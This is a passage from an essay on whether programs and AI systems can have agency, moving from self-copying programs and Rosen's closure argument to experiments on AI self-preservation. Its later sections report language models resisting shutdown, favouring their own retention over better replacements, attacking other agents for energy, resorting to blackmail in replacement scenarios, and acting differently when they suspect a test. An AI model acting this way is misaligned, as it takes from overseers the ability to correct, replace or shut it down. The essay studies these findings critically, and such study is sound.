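| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 0.094 million |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program apart. When bytes are drawn uniformly, about one random program in 29 million is a replicator, so a soup of 131,072 programs would start with one only about once in 220 runs. The 2024 paper was therefore right that a lucky start is rare. But interaction is not a particularly good way to search, because random sampling with the right mixture of bytes can find a replicator sooner.

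This comparison slightly understates the soup's performance. The people who chose the better mixtures knew which bytes were commands, and they replaced whole programs at every attempt. When Knierim and colleagues instead mutated one byte in a hundred, with every value equally likely, the first replicator appeared after about 440 million programs. The soup changes bytes at a similar rate and needed far fewer programs, presumably in part because the programs' own activity shifts the mixture. With the best mixture, though, even mutating one byte in two hundred took fewer programs than the soup.

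Replicators need interaction to spread, because programs that mutate separately never copy themselves onto one another. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could combine already joined pieces into longer strings. Replicators still appeared, but they didn't take over.

Both steps happen without a goal. The first copying loop arises by accident, through either interaction or mutation, and spreads by turning its partners into copies of itself. This explanation assumes only bounded systems, here strings of 64 bytes, and a computer to run them.

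### Replicators that solve problems

These replicators do nothing except copy. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues also gave programs polynomials to calculate. They filled a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s, with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial. Before a program could interact with another, the computer tested it on three inputs. A program that passed had a 100 per cent chance of getting its turn, less a penalty for taking many steps, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance.

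Passing the test only gave a program more meetings, in which it still had to copy itself. A program that calculated its polynomial perfectly but couldn't copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could.

The first replicators to spread used a long chain of commands, with each pair copying two bytes. The chain filled all 32 bytes of the program, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these replicators multiplied. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. Mutations were less likely to break them, so they took over even when there were no polynomials to solve, but having polynomials to solve sped this up.

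Cicala and colleagues supplied the polynomials, the test, the better odds for passing, the penalty, the division into groups and the mutations. The goal of calculating a polynomial therefore came from outside the programs, like the rewards that Hamidi and Deacon criticise in reinforcement learning. The copying wasn't supplied in the same way, because nobody rewarded it. Copying themselves didn't make the programs better at arithmetic either, since they solved more of the harder polynomials when the experimenters built copying into the system.

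### Persisting and maintaining

Unlike a bacterium, a program in the soup doesn't fall apart when it stops working. If nothing mutated it and it never met another program, it would stay the same for as long as the computer stored it. The main danger to a replicator is another program overwriting it, and a replicator in the second position does nothing to prevent that.

A family of replicators is a better candidate for self-maintenance than any of its members. Programs keep mutating and overwriting one another, so a family that stopped copying would gradually vanish. Whichever working copy comes first in a pair replaces the other, so copying can repair a damaged partner or damage an intact one. The copying loop does not distinguish between these outcomes, although selection will remove copies that no longer work.

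Each copying loop makes another loop and comes out unchanged, like Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes, so a family of these loops may meet the bare definition of closure of constraints. However, the programs in the soup don't make or repair almost everything they need to run, including the processor, the memory and the power supply. López-Díaz and Gershenson say something similar about viruses, which take part in evolution but don't by themselves regenerate the conditions they need. But a virus relies on a cell that maintains itself, while people have to maintain the computer that runs the soup.

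Whether the replicators have purposes depends on which theory we apply. On the selected-effects theory, a copying loop from the second generation onwards has the function of copying, since it exists because an earlier loop copied. On the organisational theory it has no such function, because copying doesn't keep the copier in existence. The soup can't show which theory is right, but its replicators copy themselves without maintaining themselves, while organisms nearly always do both.

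### Rosen's closed loop

Some theorists think no program could have what an organism has, however the program arose. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave the best-known argument for this. He borrowed Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings a change about, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. Rosen argued that an organism is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that processes inside it produce every efficient cause it needs.

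Rosen began developing a mathematical model of this in 1958. Let A be the materials a cell takes in and B the things it makes from them:

- f, the metabolism, turns A into B.
- Φ, the repair system, uses B to make f.
- β uses f to make Φ.

By "repair" Rosen meant replacing components that wear out. Something must also replace β, and so on, which threatens a regress. Rosen stopped it by giving β's job to something the cell already makes. Suppose b is one of the products in B, and the repair system makes f from it, so that Φ(b) = f. If only one of the possible repair systems would make f from b, then b and f together determine what Φ is. So b can take the place of β, and the metabolism produces b anyway. (It is hard to say what this uniqueness condition would amount to in a real cell.)

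In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no computer program could completely model such a system. The metabolism depends on the repair system, the repair system depends on b, and b depends on the metabolism. We can't specify any of them without the others, whereas Rosen thought we could always specify a machine's parts separately. Logicians call a definition impredicative if it defines something by reference to a collection that includes it. The biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr, who extended Rosen's model, describes a related "starting problem" in which none of the parts can begin to work until all of them are present.

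Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues accept Rosen's conclusion in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They allow that a program may approximate parts of what an organism does, but deny that any could capture all of it.

Critics have attacked both the proof and the conclusion. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that the proof contains a mistake, and Rosen's former student A. H. Louie replied that they had misunderstood it. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can act on functions, including themselves. This language can express exactly what a computer can compute. Mossio and his colleagues concluded that closure alone does not rule out computation, but they left open whether some other feature of life might.

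Circular dependence doesn't always prevent a computer from finding an answer. Suppose that x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2. If a program guesses 0 for both and keeps applying the two equations, it gets 1 for each, then 1.5, then 1.75, and comes as close as we like to the answer, 2. A cell doesn't start from nothing either, because each daughter cell inherits enzymes, ribosomes and a membrane that already work together. How the first such set came together is a question about the origin of life, and the starting problem doesn't show that it couldn't have happened gradually.

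Adding time also relaxes the model's circular dependence. López-Díaz and Gershenson assign each process in Hofmeyr's version its own timescale, so that current enzymes depend on earlier assembly machinery. They then describe the result as a Bayesian network, which a computer can use to calculate the probability of each component's present state from the earlier states it depends on. They don't offer this as a refutation of Rosen, and they think an organism can rebuild the network itself, adding variables and connections as it develops and evolves.

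A defender of Rosen can say that all these models leave something out, since Rosen claimed only that no computable model is complete. That position is consistent, but closure alone no longer supports it. The defender needs to identify something organisms do that no program could reproduce.

### Deciding what matters

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already decided what to consider and what counts as a solution. Organisms live in a "large world", where they have to pick out what is relevant before they can solve any problem. A mouse crossing a yard, for example, could attend to the smell of cheese, the shadow of a hawk or the number of bricks in the wall.

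Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could make all of these choices about what is relevant. Rules of thumb can narrow a search, but applying the right rule requires recognising the kind of situation one is in, which already means knowing which features matter. Searching for the relevant features doesn't help, because that search needs limits, and finding the right limits requires another search. Nor can anyone list the relevant features in advance, since they have no property in common and there may be no end to them. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance is not completely formalisable, and that organisms, which do cope with it, can't be doing so by running an algorithm.

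The regress arises for anything that has to work out what to ignore, but *E. coli* never has to dismiss the bricks in a wall, because nothing in the cell responds to bricks. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe a bacterium's responses as habits that evolved by trial and error over many generations, with no awareness and little flexibility. If inheriting the right receptors is enough to solve the problem of relevance, it is hard to see why a program couldn't inherit its sensitivities too.

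In one small example from Cicala and colleagues' simulation, the computer gave each program its test input through a storage location in the processor called register D. When programs met to interact, the register always contained zero. Some lineages came to use this difference as a cue. If the register wasn't zero, they stopped early and avoided the penalty for taking many steps. If it was zero, they carried on and copied themselves. The experimenters had put the input there for another reason, and nobody had programmed in the fact that register D could reveal a test.

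Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the register and the penalty that made the cue useful were both part of the small world from the start. No program in that soup could grow a new register, whereas lineages of animals have evolved new senses. That difference is real, but it may only be a difference in how rich the two worlds are. Eyes contain the same chemical elements as skin, so new senses also come from new arrangements of old parts.

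They also compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a bacterium doesn't need to prove anything to reach sugar. Even if nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance, it doesn't follow that each organism has an ability that goes beyond algorithms, because the organism doesn't have such a theory either.

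Their conclusion is also in some tension with their physics. They say their account needs no new forces or fundamental laws. If the known laws determine what a cell's molecules do, or at least the probabilities, and a computer could in principle calculate this to any accuracy, then a program could match the cell's behaviour, however unwieldy the program was. Jaeger and colleagues reject the general claim that every physical process is computable, so they would deny that a computer could always do this calculation. Failing that, they could say that such a program would predict the cell's behaviour without explaining what matters to the cell. This objection is more plausible, but it is about explanation, and someone could make it even if every organism were computable.

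### Simulating a cell and being one

Jaeger and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on formalisation. They argue that something can be relevant to a system only if things can be good or bad for that system. Much as Jonas did, they think things are good or bad for organisms because organisms can perish. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, on their view. It pursues nothing on its own, and somebody has to start it.

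The point about starting seems minor, since a bacterium is also started by something else, its mother cell. The point about perishing is stronger, and it fits the programs in the soup. A replicator can disappear, but not because it failed to keep itself going. But that is due to what runs the algorithm, not to its being an algorithm. A machine that continually had to make and replace its own processor or fall apart would have as much at stake as a bacterium, at least on an organisational theory, even if the processor ran a program.

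In a computer model of closure, such as a simulated cell, simulated ribosomes make simulated enzymes, but the transistors that do the work come from a factory and don't depend on whether the simulated cell lives. Mossio, Longo and Stewart's result can therefore show that closure can be computed without showing that a computer running their model would be closed. Some simulated activities do produce the real result, however. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a program that copies itself on a simulated Z80 produces a second copy of its bytes. Copying bytes only requires the right pattern to appear again, whereas metabolism requires matter and energy to go through particular changes.

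Jaeger and colleagues use the same distinction in the other direction, arguing that even an excellent simulation of a cell wouldn't show that the cell is a computer, just as a good weather forecast doesn't show that the atmosphere is calculating. They go further and say that "computation" originally meant a procedure that people carry out, so that finding it in physical processes mistakes a description of those processes for the processes themselves.

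That seems too restrictive, because there are better and worse reasons for saying that a physical system computes. Cotler and colleagues require that translating between the system's states and the symbols be simpler than the computation we attribute to the system. Otherwise the translation itself could be performing the computation. Someone could match the successive states of a stone to the moves of a winning chess game, but only after working out the game. By this standard, a bacterium's comparison of present and past sugar levels may well be a computation, since its receptors and methyl groups track those levels in a simple way. Much of what else happens in the cell may not be.

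Whether physical processes can explain agency doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. If Jaeger and colleagues are right, agency isn't computational, but it is still physical. They derive an organism's first goal, staying alive, from its closure, without assuming a subject at the start. Their account therefore has the same difficulty as other organisational theories in explaining why being maintained should matter to the thing maintained.

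### López-Díaz and Gershenson's middle position

López-Díaz and Gershenson call their view "computationally enactivist". Enactivists hold that living things make sense of the world by maintaining themselves in it. López-Díaz and Gershenson think computational theories are right that agency needs structured internal organisation, but wrong to treat symbol manipulation as enough. They think enactivists are right to begin with living bodies, but often don't specify what organisation is required. López-Díaz and Gershenson try to specify it by separating four conditions that other writers tend to conflate.

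| Condition | What it requires | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system makes and renews the constraints it needs to continue | A candle flame |
| Goal-directedness | The system's organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive | A thermostat, whose goal comes from outside |
| Agency | The system also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen | A cell that rebuilds itself but can't sense or respond to anything outside it |
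| Open-endedness | The system can change which things it senses, controls and aims at | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed range |

They derive this by starting with a full model of a cell that senses and responds, removing one relation at a time, and asking what the remaining system could still do. They don't intend it as a sequence of evolutionary stages. Some of the resulting systems have memory without autonomy, for instance, and we can't rank all the systems in a single order.

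The programs in the soup replicate and evolve, but they don't meet even the first condition because they copy only their bytes, not the processor that interprets them. A cell has what the biologist Howard Pattee called semantic closure, since its genes help build the ribosomes and other machinery that read them. Von Neumann's machine has something similar, because it builds its offspring a constructor that can read its tape.

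López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measuring this. They take all the interpreters that a system needs, weight each by how much the system's survival depends on it, and calculate

semantic closure = weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains ÷ weight of all the interpreters it needs.

A program in the soup scores 0 if the processor is the only interpreter, while a cell should score close to 1. The score depends on where we draw the system's boundary, because a program together with its computer and the engineers who maintain it would score much higher. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that investigators must choose a boundary first, but want them to test it. A biologist would disable a structure that supposedly belongs to the closed network and see whether the rest of the network restores or replaces it. If the network can't, or if the experimenter has to supply the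 missing part, the claim of closure is weaker.

The condition for agency is less clear. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a system can anticipate without a separate device for making predictions, by using traces of its past to influence what it does next. *E. coli* seems to do this with its methyl groups, but so does a thermostat that responds to how long an error has lasted. They exclude the thermostat because it depends on people for its sensor, its target and its repairs, but that dependence has more to do with autonomy than with anticipation. They also suggest a separate test for anticipation, in which researchers disrupt the internal states that supposedly carry it and see whether the system then copes worse with new conditions, after allowing for general damage.

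On their definition, the lineages that evolved to use register D probably aren't open-ended either, because they evolved a new use for an existing part of the processor but couldn't alter the processor or the test. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that an artificial system could count as an agent if it maintained itself, had norms of its own and anticipated in the right way. They think ordinary machines don't meet these conditions because people still repair them and supply their goals.

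## Self-preservation in AI systems (2008 onwards)

A machine that gets its goals and repairs from people may still have a reason to stay switched on. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues this using the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. It doesn't need to fear anything to have this reason. Omohundro warned that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

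In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps the agent achieve something else.

### A robot that recharges

Suppose a cleaning robot's program gives a finished job the value 1 and an unfinished one the value 0. The robot will finish with probability 0.3 if it skips recharging and 0.9 if it recharges first. The program compares

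skip recharging: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

recharge: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

and sends the robot to the charger. No term in either sum refers to a self or gives any value to survival. The battery matters only because a robot with a flat battery leaves the floor dirty.

The program needs a simple self-model, because it has to predict that an empty battery will stop the work. A chess program that represents only the board and the pieces can't take a power cut into account, however well it plays. So Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that represent their own operation as affecting whether they achieve their goals, but it doesn't require a subject of experience.

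If a second robot would finish the job with probability 0.95 and only one of the two can use the charger, the first robot should give up the charger and let its own battery run down, as long as it cares only about the floor. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a similar exception, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals may destroy itself to make way for the other.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, defines a system that treats its survival purely as a means. Let s and s′ be two situations that differ only in whether the system is running. If G measures how well its goal is achieved and U measures how much it values the situation, then

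U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′).

The second robot makes it possible to test whether the first preserves itself only as a means, because a system that does so should let a better replacement take over. If the first robot's program also gave some value v to the robot's own operation, the robot would keep the charger whenever 0.9 + v was greater than 0.95, or v was more than 0.05.

### What else the system wants

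In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro described these reasons as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this leaves a large gap. Even if staying on helps with one of a system's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together, because the system may also have goals such as respecting people's preferences.

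Suppose the cleaning robot's program gives a value w to stopping when the owner says so. The owner tells it to stop, and it would otherwise finish the job with probability 0.9. It stops if w is greater than 0.9 and carries on if w is smaller. Omohundro's argument explains why carrying on has some value, but not how large w is. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about which goals systems have and how they weigh them. (His main concern is whether people could shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe, and he notes that a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals.)

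A defender can say that companies train AI systems to finish long tasks, and that a system that ignored obstacles to finishing them would be of little use. Some systems will therefore probably have a reason to keep running. Experiments are needed to determine how strong that reason is compared with their other goals.

### Models that judge their own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in much the same position as the first cleaning robot. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gives test scores for an AI system in current use and a proposed replacement, whose average score is up to 5 percentage points higher. The model has to recommend keeping the current system or switching, once after being told it is the current system and once after being told it is the replacement.

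The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system and switching when it is the new one. A consistent model would give the same recommendation in both roles. The method doesn't ask models whether they want to survive, because they may have been trained to say no.

Of the 23 models in the study, 13 had rates above 40 per cent. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models often cited switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they were cast as the system in use, but dismissed the same costs when cast as the replacement. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close. Reasoning at length before answering lowered the rate, from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent for one small model.

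Migliarini and colleagues also had models compare the two systems as outsiders. These verdicts agreed more with the recommendations models made as the replacement than with those they made as the system being replaced, so most of the inconsistency came from a bias against being replaced. But a low rate of inconsistency doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a separate test with real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some that scored worse than it did.

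A system whose only goal was to get the work done would accept replacement by a better one, unless the losses from switching outweighed the gains. So the results don't fit the cleaning robot's reasoning very well. But they are also hard to interpret as a wish to survive, because the same model produces arguments for whichever side it is assigned. When it is assigned the role of the replacement, it isn't yet operating in the scenario, so it has no operation to preserve.

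### Agents that run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of agents competing for food. An agent loses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, gains 50 when it reaches food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents these rules but didn't tell them to survive.

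In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and agents using two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. One Gemini model stopped attacking, while the other's attack rate didn't change.

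All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five out of six without the extra sentence and in one out of six with it. A difference that large would occur about one time in twelve even if the sentence had no effect.

In another test, agents had to fetch treasure along a route that was either safe or crossed poisoned ground that would soon kill them. GPT-4o followed the instruction every time when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as the model putting survival before the task. However, the models that always went into the poison got only about half as far as on the safe route, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have had little reason to go.

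### Models that face shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report tests from 2025 in which thirteen models learned partway through a simple task that they would soon be shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish the task. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they had no instruction to allow shutdown. One instruction to allow it reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

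Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. They built a similar test, in which a model had to solve maths problems and was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including harmless ones such as trying to hand in answers early. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7 per cent of the time. It complied 84 per cent of the time when the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, and 100 per cent when they also made clear that this took priority over the maths. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials.

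Telling the model it would be wiped and replaced did not change the last result. Gemini also always complied, even with the original instructions, if the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. The two OpenAI models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, o3 and o4-mini, did the same in 500 trials each.

Anthropic got a different result when it gave sixteen models access to the email of fictional companies that planned to replace them. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that most of them resorted to blackmail, spying or similar acts when the researchers had removed the less harmful options. Anthropic said it hadn't seen this in real use. It also says, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, that most models still used blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their goals.

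### What would tell the explanations apart

If an AI system resists shutdown only as a means to finishing a task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished or another system can do it better. Gemini's behaviour after submitting its answers fits this prediction, but Anthropic's result with a replacement that had the same goals seems not to. However, some models in Anthropic's test doubted that the replacement shared their goals, and a model with that doubt can still be resisting only as a means to its goal.

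If ambiguous instructions cause the resistance, clear ones should end it, as they did for Rajamanoharan and Nanda. That result is also compatible with the first explanation, because unclear instructions may lead a model to put the maths first, which gives it a reason to stay on. A critic commenting on the post argued that clear instructions may outweigh that reason without removing it. Someone, apparently one of the post's authors, replied that a model pursuing the task it has just been given is different from one with a lasting drive to preserve itself. The critic thought the danger was much the same if a model worked out afresh in every session that staying on was useful, with "no need for continuity in goals, or self-identity".

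Masumori and Ikegami favour a third explanation, that models learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Mao also thinks this is the most likely source of the blackmail. If they are right, resistance should depend on whether a situation resembles a human story about survival, even when staying on serves no goal. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they removed the word "kill" from their instructions, but they apparently left in the statement that agents "die". A better test would describe the same choice without words about life and death, or compare models trained with and without survival stories. According to Chin, a follow-up study that Anthropic published in May 2026 found that training Claude on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This suggests that training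 text affects the behaviour, though it doesn't show where models first learned it.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a language model plays characters. On this view, a model that pleads not to be switched off is playing a character who would plead. This is compatible with the imitation theory, which concerns where models learned the behaviour rather than how they produce it. To test for role-play, researchers could keep the task and the threat the same and change only the character. If the model stops resisting when it plays someone who doesn't mind being switched off, the original character caused the resistance. The results from Migliarini and colleagues are some evidence for role-play, since the models' recommendations often changed with the role.

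None of these four explanations requires a model to value its own operation as an end. The best evidence that a model did so would be that it gave up some success at its tasks to keep running. It would have to do this in many unrelated tasks, whatever character it was playing, and even with clear instructions that shutdown came first. In the example of the two robots, this would be evidence that v is greater than zero. The findings so far allow for at most a weak preference of this kind. Chin reports that models in the shutdown tests resisted more when they learned that they would never run again, but the threat of being wiped had no effect on Gemini once its instructions were clear.

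Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In a third of the trials in which Gemini didn't comply with the original instructions, it wrote about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In Anthropic's study, Claude was more likely to use blackmail when it reasoned as if the situation were real. An experiment can't separate the explanations if the model doesn't believe anything is at stake.

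### Weights, conversations and characters

A cleaning robot has one body and one battery, so it is fairly clear what it would be preserving. A language model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, can exist in many copies and be used in thousands of conversations at once. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a chatbot's "I" may refer to the model, the service, a character, a session or a role in the conversation. The word alone doesn't establish that anything has the mental states the chatbot describes.

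Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to "quasi-agents", systems that we can interpret as having beliefs and desires, whether or not they really have them. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model itself as a candidate for what people are talking to, partly because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation may move between data centres and one machine handles many conversations.

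A third candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping basket, which remains the same basket even though computers around the world store and display it. Because a company may switch models partway through a conversation, Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

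The candidates would survive different events.

| Candidate | The conversation moves to another machine | Someone deletes the conversation | Another model takes over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Survive | Survive | Survive if someone keeps a copy |
| Running hardware | No longer involved | Survives | May no longer be involved |
| Virtual instance | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Thread | Survives | Ends | Survives |
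| Character | Survives | May reappear elsewhere | Survives if the new model can play it |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and Birch argues that little connects these steps except the transcript and the fact that the weights are the same. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step also draws on signals that the model computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 8 of the relevant units in each, the step that follows 100 earlier tokens draws on

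8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

such signals, each made up of 128 numbers. They conclude that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread, because these connections don't carry over to a different model. Birch could answer that the weights and the transcript determine all these signals, so another machine could recompute them. That is true, but it is also what allows a virtual instance to survive a move between machines.

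Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both the view that an individual is a character within one conversation and the view that it is a character that one model plays in many conversations. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a character arises between the user and one or more models, as each side predicts what the other will do. They don't claim that such characters are conscious.

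The experiments differed in what they threatened. Masumori and Ikegami seem to have run both starving agents on the same model, so an attack prolonged the existence of a character with a name, an energy level and a memory of its last three moves, but did not protect the model's weights. In the replacement scenarios, describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning the same model after further training, reduced one model's self-preservation rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that models resist less when they see their successor as a continuation of themselves. But a company might also expect fewer problems when switching to a similar system, so ordinary caution could produce the same answer.

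Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of another model, often without being given a reason to. If the same mechanism leads models to protect themselves, it may not depend on a self-model.

### Goals, self-models and subjects

The experiments are good evidence that language models can act on goals they receive in their instructions and treat shutdown as an obstacle to those goals. They are much weaker evidence that the models have a lasting goal of their own to survive. An instruction to solve maths problems is an extrinsic purpose, like the reward an engineer sets in reinforcement learning.

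A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its work must connect a warning about a machine with its own ability to continue, so it uses a self-model, at least in a thin sense. But one sentence can change whether the model identifies itself as the old system or the new one. The four-legged robot that learned its own shape had a more securely anchored self-model, because its sensors and motors tied it to one body. A language model in these tests has to rely mostly on how it is described in the text.

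None of this behaviour shows whether there is a subject of experience. A model that imitated human writing could plead movingly for its life whether or not it felt anything, and the cleaning robot's calculations would send it to the charger either way. Migliarini and colleagues explicitly use "self" to mean only the role a system has in a particular context.

Self-preservation also differs from self-maintenance. A language model that avoided every shutdown would still depend on people for its electricity and hardware, like the self-copying programs in the soup. By the organisational theory's standard, it would therefore have no more stake in continuing than a thermostat has.
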